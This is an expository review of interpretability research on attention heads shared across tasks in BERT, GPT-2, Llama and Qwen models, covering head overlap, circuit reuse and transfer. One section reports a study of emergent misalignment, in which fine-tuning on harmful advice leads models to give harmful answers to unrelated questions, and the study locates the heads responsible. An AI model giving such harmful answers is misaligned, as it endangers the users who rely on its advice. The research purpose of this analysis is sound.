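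Even a head that passed every test for inheritance might not be equally important to both tasks, because its importance also depends on how later layers use its output, and fine-tuning changes those layers most. For example, layer 4, head 1 could match words identically in two models but matter in only one. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that tasks are much harder to separate with a frozen encoder than after normal fine-tuning. Pre-training may supply most of the shared heads, and fine-tuning may then determine how much each task depends on them.

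## Shared heads in generative language models

A generative language model predicts the next token of a text. It can do many tasks with the same weights because the prompt can describe a task or give worked examples of it (in-context learning). Each head therefore has the same weights for every task, as in the BERT that Li and colleagues trained on several tasks, so differences between fine-tuning runs can't lower the overlap in important heads between tasks.

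A result from one model comes from a single training run, so it matters whether it recurs in other models. Unlike fine-tuned BERT, a prompted model must also determine from the prompt what kind of answer to give, and the heads that do this could serve any task with a similar prompt.

### Finding the possible labels and choosing between them

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Haolin Yang, Hakaze Cho and Naoya Inoue separate task recognition from task learning. They tested six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on seven datasets, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Two of the datasets are film reviews labelled for sentiment (SST-2 and MR), and three are inference tasks (RTE, SNLI and CB).

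Task recognition means working out which labels are possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative". Task learning means working out which of them is right for the input. Let $o_h$ be the vector that head *h* adds at the last token of the prompt, $u_y$ the vector that the model uses to score label *y* as the next token, and $P$ the projection onto the space that the label vectors span. If $y^*$ is the correct label, the head's two scores are

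$$\mathrm{TR}_h = \lVert P\,o_h \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{TL}_h = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{\,y \neq y^*}\; o_h \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y})}{\lVert P\,o_h \rVert}$$

Suppose two labels have perpendicular vectors of length 1. A head that adds 3 units towards the correct label and 1 towards the wrong one has a recognition score of 3.2 and a learning score of 0.63. A head that adds 0.3 and 0.1 units has a recognition score of 0.32, but its learning score is also 0.63. Because the learning score doesn't depend on a head's strength, very weak heads can rank high, which may make the ranking by learning score noisier.

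Yang and colleagues compared the top 3% of heads across all 21 pairs of datasets. In all six models, task-recognition heads overlapped more between datasets than task-learning heads did, and their scores correlated more strongly. The comparison averages over the pairs, so it can't show whether SST-2 shares more heads with MR than with RTE.

They also tested a prompt that combines two tasks: naming a country's capital and giving the opposite of an adjective. For "France, big", the model should answer "Paris, small".

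| Agreement between the two tasks | Task-recognition heads | Task-learning heads |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of the top heads | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Spearman correlation across all heads | 0.84 | 0.30 |

For sets of equal size, these Jaccard values mean that the tasks share about half of their top recognition heads and just under a third of their top learning heads. Clustering by layer explains little of this overlap. Recognition heads are mostly near the top of Llama3-8B's 32 layers, but even if all of them were in the last eight, random sets of 3% of the model's heads drawn from those layers would share only about an eighth of their members.

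Yang and colleagues then removed the top recognition heads for SST-2 and tested the models on the other datasets. In the three Llama models, accuracy on RTE, CB and MR fell almost to zero. The effect was smaller on SNLI and TREC, a dataset of question types. It was also generally weaker in the two Qwen models.

Accuracy near zero on RTE means that the model had mostly stopped answering "true" or "false" at all. RTE has two labels, so a model that had lost only its ability to judge inference would still be right about half the time. The result therefore doesn't show that inference depends on the heads for sentiment. Removing SST-2's task-learning heads and retesting RTE would better test whether the two judgements share heads.

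Fine-tuned BERT does not need task recognition, because its classifier can output only the labels of its task. Its important heads therefore correspond more closely to the task-learning heads, which vary more between datasets than the task-recognition heads do.

### Copying a name and copying a colour

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* examines what the shared heads do. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. In indirect object identification, the model should complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the harbour, and Tom gave a map to" with "Anna". In Colored Objects, the model reads a list of three objects and their colours, and should then name the colour of a specified one.

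Merullo and colleagues used path patching to find the heads. They replaced a head's output with its output on a slightly different prompt, let the change reach only chosen later parts of the model, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. They began with the heads that affect the answer directly and worked backwards.

In both tasks, the model first uses heads that detect a repeated word and finally uses "mover" heads that copy a word into the answer. Between these steps, in the name task, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name so that they copy the other one. In the colour task, "content gatherer" heads instead pass on which object the question is about, so the mover heads attend to its colour.

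The tasks share 25 of the 32 heads that are most important to either one, a Jaccard index of 78%. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head belong to the name task, and three content gatherers belong to the colour task. The sets have 29 and 28 heads, and random sets of those sizes would share about two. Merullo and colleagues caution that they have no exact way to quantify overlap. They also point out that such overlap isn't inevitable, because in GPT-2 Small the circuit for a "greater than" task shares essentially no heads with the one for the name task.

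GPT-2 Medium answered 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three colours. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

This doesn't show that the model could have solved the task alone, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The negative mover head also lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so directing it to the wrong colours was bound to help. Changing only the three inhibition heads gives better evidence. It raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for the name task. The same heads therefore seem to interact in the same way on both tasks, which is stronger evidence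 of a shared function than any of the BERT studies provide.

Even so, overlap alone doesn't show that two tasks share a method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five models for the heads and feed-forward blocks important to each of six tasks, including the name task, addition and science questions. They then removed one task's components and tested all six tasks. With one method of scoring components, removing a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

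Much of this overlap involves feed-forward blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks share 14 feed-forward blocks and only three heads. One head attends mainly to the token that begins every text, and the other two attend to relevant words whatever the task. The results are therefore little help in estimating how many heads two tasks share, but they show that a component may be shared simply because every task needs it.

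Which heads counted as important also depended more on the scoring method than on the task. The sets of heads that two methods selected for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the sets that one of those methods selected for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

### Three copies fine-tuned on harmful advice

The closest parallel to separately fine-tuned BERTs is in Haseeb and Tahir's *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. Models trained on such narrow data can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

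For each copy, Haseeb and Tahir calculated the average difference between the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless responses. This gives a direction $d$ at layer 23. They then ran the original model on a prompt, replaced one head's output with that head's output in the fine-tuned copy, and measured how far the vector $x$ at the last token of the prompt turned towards $d$:

$$\mathrm{restoration} = \cos(x_{\mathrm{patched}}, d) - \cos(x_{\mathrm{original}}, d)$$

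They ranked the 368 heads below layer 23 by this score, averaged over 50 prompts. Three heads appear in all three top-five lists. Each pair of copies shares seven of its top ten heads, compared with the 0.3 expected by chance. All the top-five heads are in layers 17 to 22, but even two random sets of ten heads from those six layers would share only about one head. The full rankings agree less well, with Spearman correlations of 0.46 to 0.60.

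| | Medicine | Finance | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five heads (layer.head) | 21.4, 21.1, 20.8, 17.3, 18.3 | 21.1, 21.4, 19.13, 18.3, 22.3 | 21.1, 21.4, 18.3, 18.0, 21.3 |
| Change in cosine from all of fine-tuning | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| Change from the top five heads together | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Change from five random heads in the same layers | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Harmful responses, fine-tuned copy | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
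| Harmful responses with the top five heads' original outputs | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Harmful responses with random heads' original outputs | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The restoration scores are small. Fine-tuning as a whole moves the cosine by less than 0.09, and the top five heads together account for 22% to 52% of that change. These heads' effect on behaviour is much larger, at least for finance and sport, although the response rates come from only nine prompts with 16 responses each.

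Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another. On average, the transplants restored between 59% and 119% of those heads' effect on the receiving copy's preference for harmful responses, so the heads are at least partly interchangeable between copies.

The restoration score measures a difference from the original model, whereas BERT importance scores measure how much the fine-tuned model depends on a head. A head whose output stayed the same would have a restoration score of zero, so inheritance from pre-training can't explain this overlap by itself. A head's output can change even if its own weights don't, because it also depends on the layers below.

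The three datasets all teach a model to give bad advice, so they are more like a pair of similar tasks, such as MNLI and RTE, than a pair of different ones, such as MNLI and SST-2. Haseeb and Tahir don't report a head ranking for a copy fine-tuned on something unrelated, so the same heads might rank high after many kinds of fine-tuning. They also used only one original model and one seed per dataset, and the medical copy wrote all the responses used to define the three directions.

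### Shared heads and transfer in arithmetic

Li and colleagues' results did not show whether tasks that share heads also help each other in training. *Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied this in small Transformers with 36 heads, trained from scratch. A model that learned only to add numbers of up to 16 digits failed on longer ones. When it also learned to subtract numbers of up to 32 digits, it could often add longer numbers.

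To compare the tasks' heads, Cai and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over a batch and recorded the loss of accuracy, which gave a map of 36 values for each task. During training, the maps for addition and subtraction became more alike when the gap between the two tasks' accuracies on long inputs narrowed. Pairs of related text-editing tasks showed a similar trend. When addition was paired with a task that only copies the first number, there was no transfer and no relation between the maps' similarity and the accuracy gap.

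These results fit the idea that shared heads help tasks to transfer, but the link between the maps and the gap could have a simpler explanation. Masking heads can't lower accuracy that is already near zero, so if the model fails at long additions, their map will be nearly blank, while the map for subtraction will not. The maps would then become more alike as addition improved, whichever heads it used. The copying task counts against this explanation, unless its gap hardly varied. Transfer also differed considerably between seeds, so training the tasks together doesn't reliably produce it.

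### Changing the language or the task

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, varied the language while keeping the task the same. They looked for retrieval heads, which attend to a fact in a long text while the model copies it out. In Qwen2.5-7B, 203 of the 784 heads met their criterion in at least one of five languages, and 117 of these (58%) met it in all five. The corresponding shares in two other models were 46% and 42%.

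Patel and colleagues then had the model find the fact in one language and state it in another. For English, German and Swahili, only two of the top 15 heads for this task were also among the top 15 for plain retrieval. Chinese had six in common and Afrikaans none. With the top 50 heads, the overlap rose to between 25 and 30, compared with about three expected by chance. Two tasks can therefore have mostly different leading heads and still share half of a larger set. The 58% can't be compared directly with the overlaps between tasks, because they count heads differently in the two comparisons.

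### How the results compare with BERT

Some findings agree with those for BERT. Related tasks tend to share important heads, and tasks with little in common can still share more of them than chance predicts. Heads chosen on one form of a task can also affect another form. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, heads selected with symbolic prompts still had an effect on prompts in ordinary language.

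The small differences that Li and Subramani found when removing components may also fit the BERT results. Li and colleagues found much less separation between tasks when they froze BERT's encoder than when they fine-tuned it. A prompted model is like the frozen encoder in that its weights don't adapt to each task. But removing feed-forward blocks along with heads could also make the tasks harder to separate.

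The overlap percentages aren't comparable. Merullo and colleagues' 78% is a Jaccard index for sets that contain about 7% of the model's heads. The 69% for MNLI and SST-2 in the jointly trained BERT is a share of each task's top heads, which make up 30% of the model's heads, so much more of the overlap could arise by chance. The studies also measure different things, such as how a head pushes the model towards a label, how it affects a copied word, or how fine-tuning changed its output.

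None of these studies reports a direct comparison of inference and sentiment. Yang and colleagues' datasets would allow one. If sentiment has its own task-learning heads, SST-2 should share more of them with MR than with TREC or SUBJ, which asks whether a sentence is subjective. Each of the four tasks uses a single input text, so the number of texts couldn't explain a difference in sharing, as it could in most of the BERT experiments.
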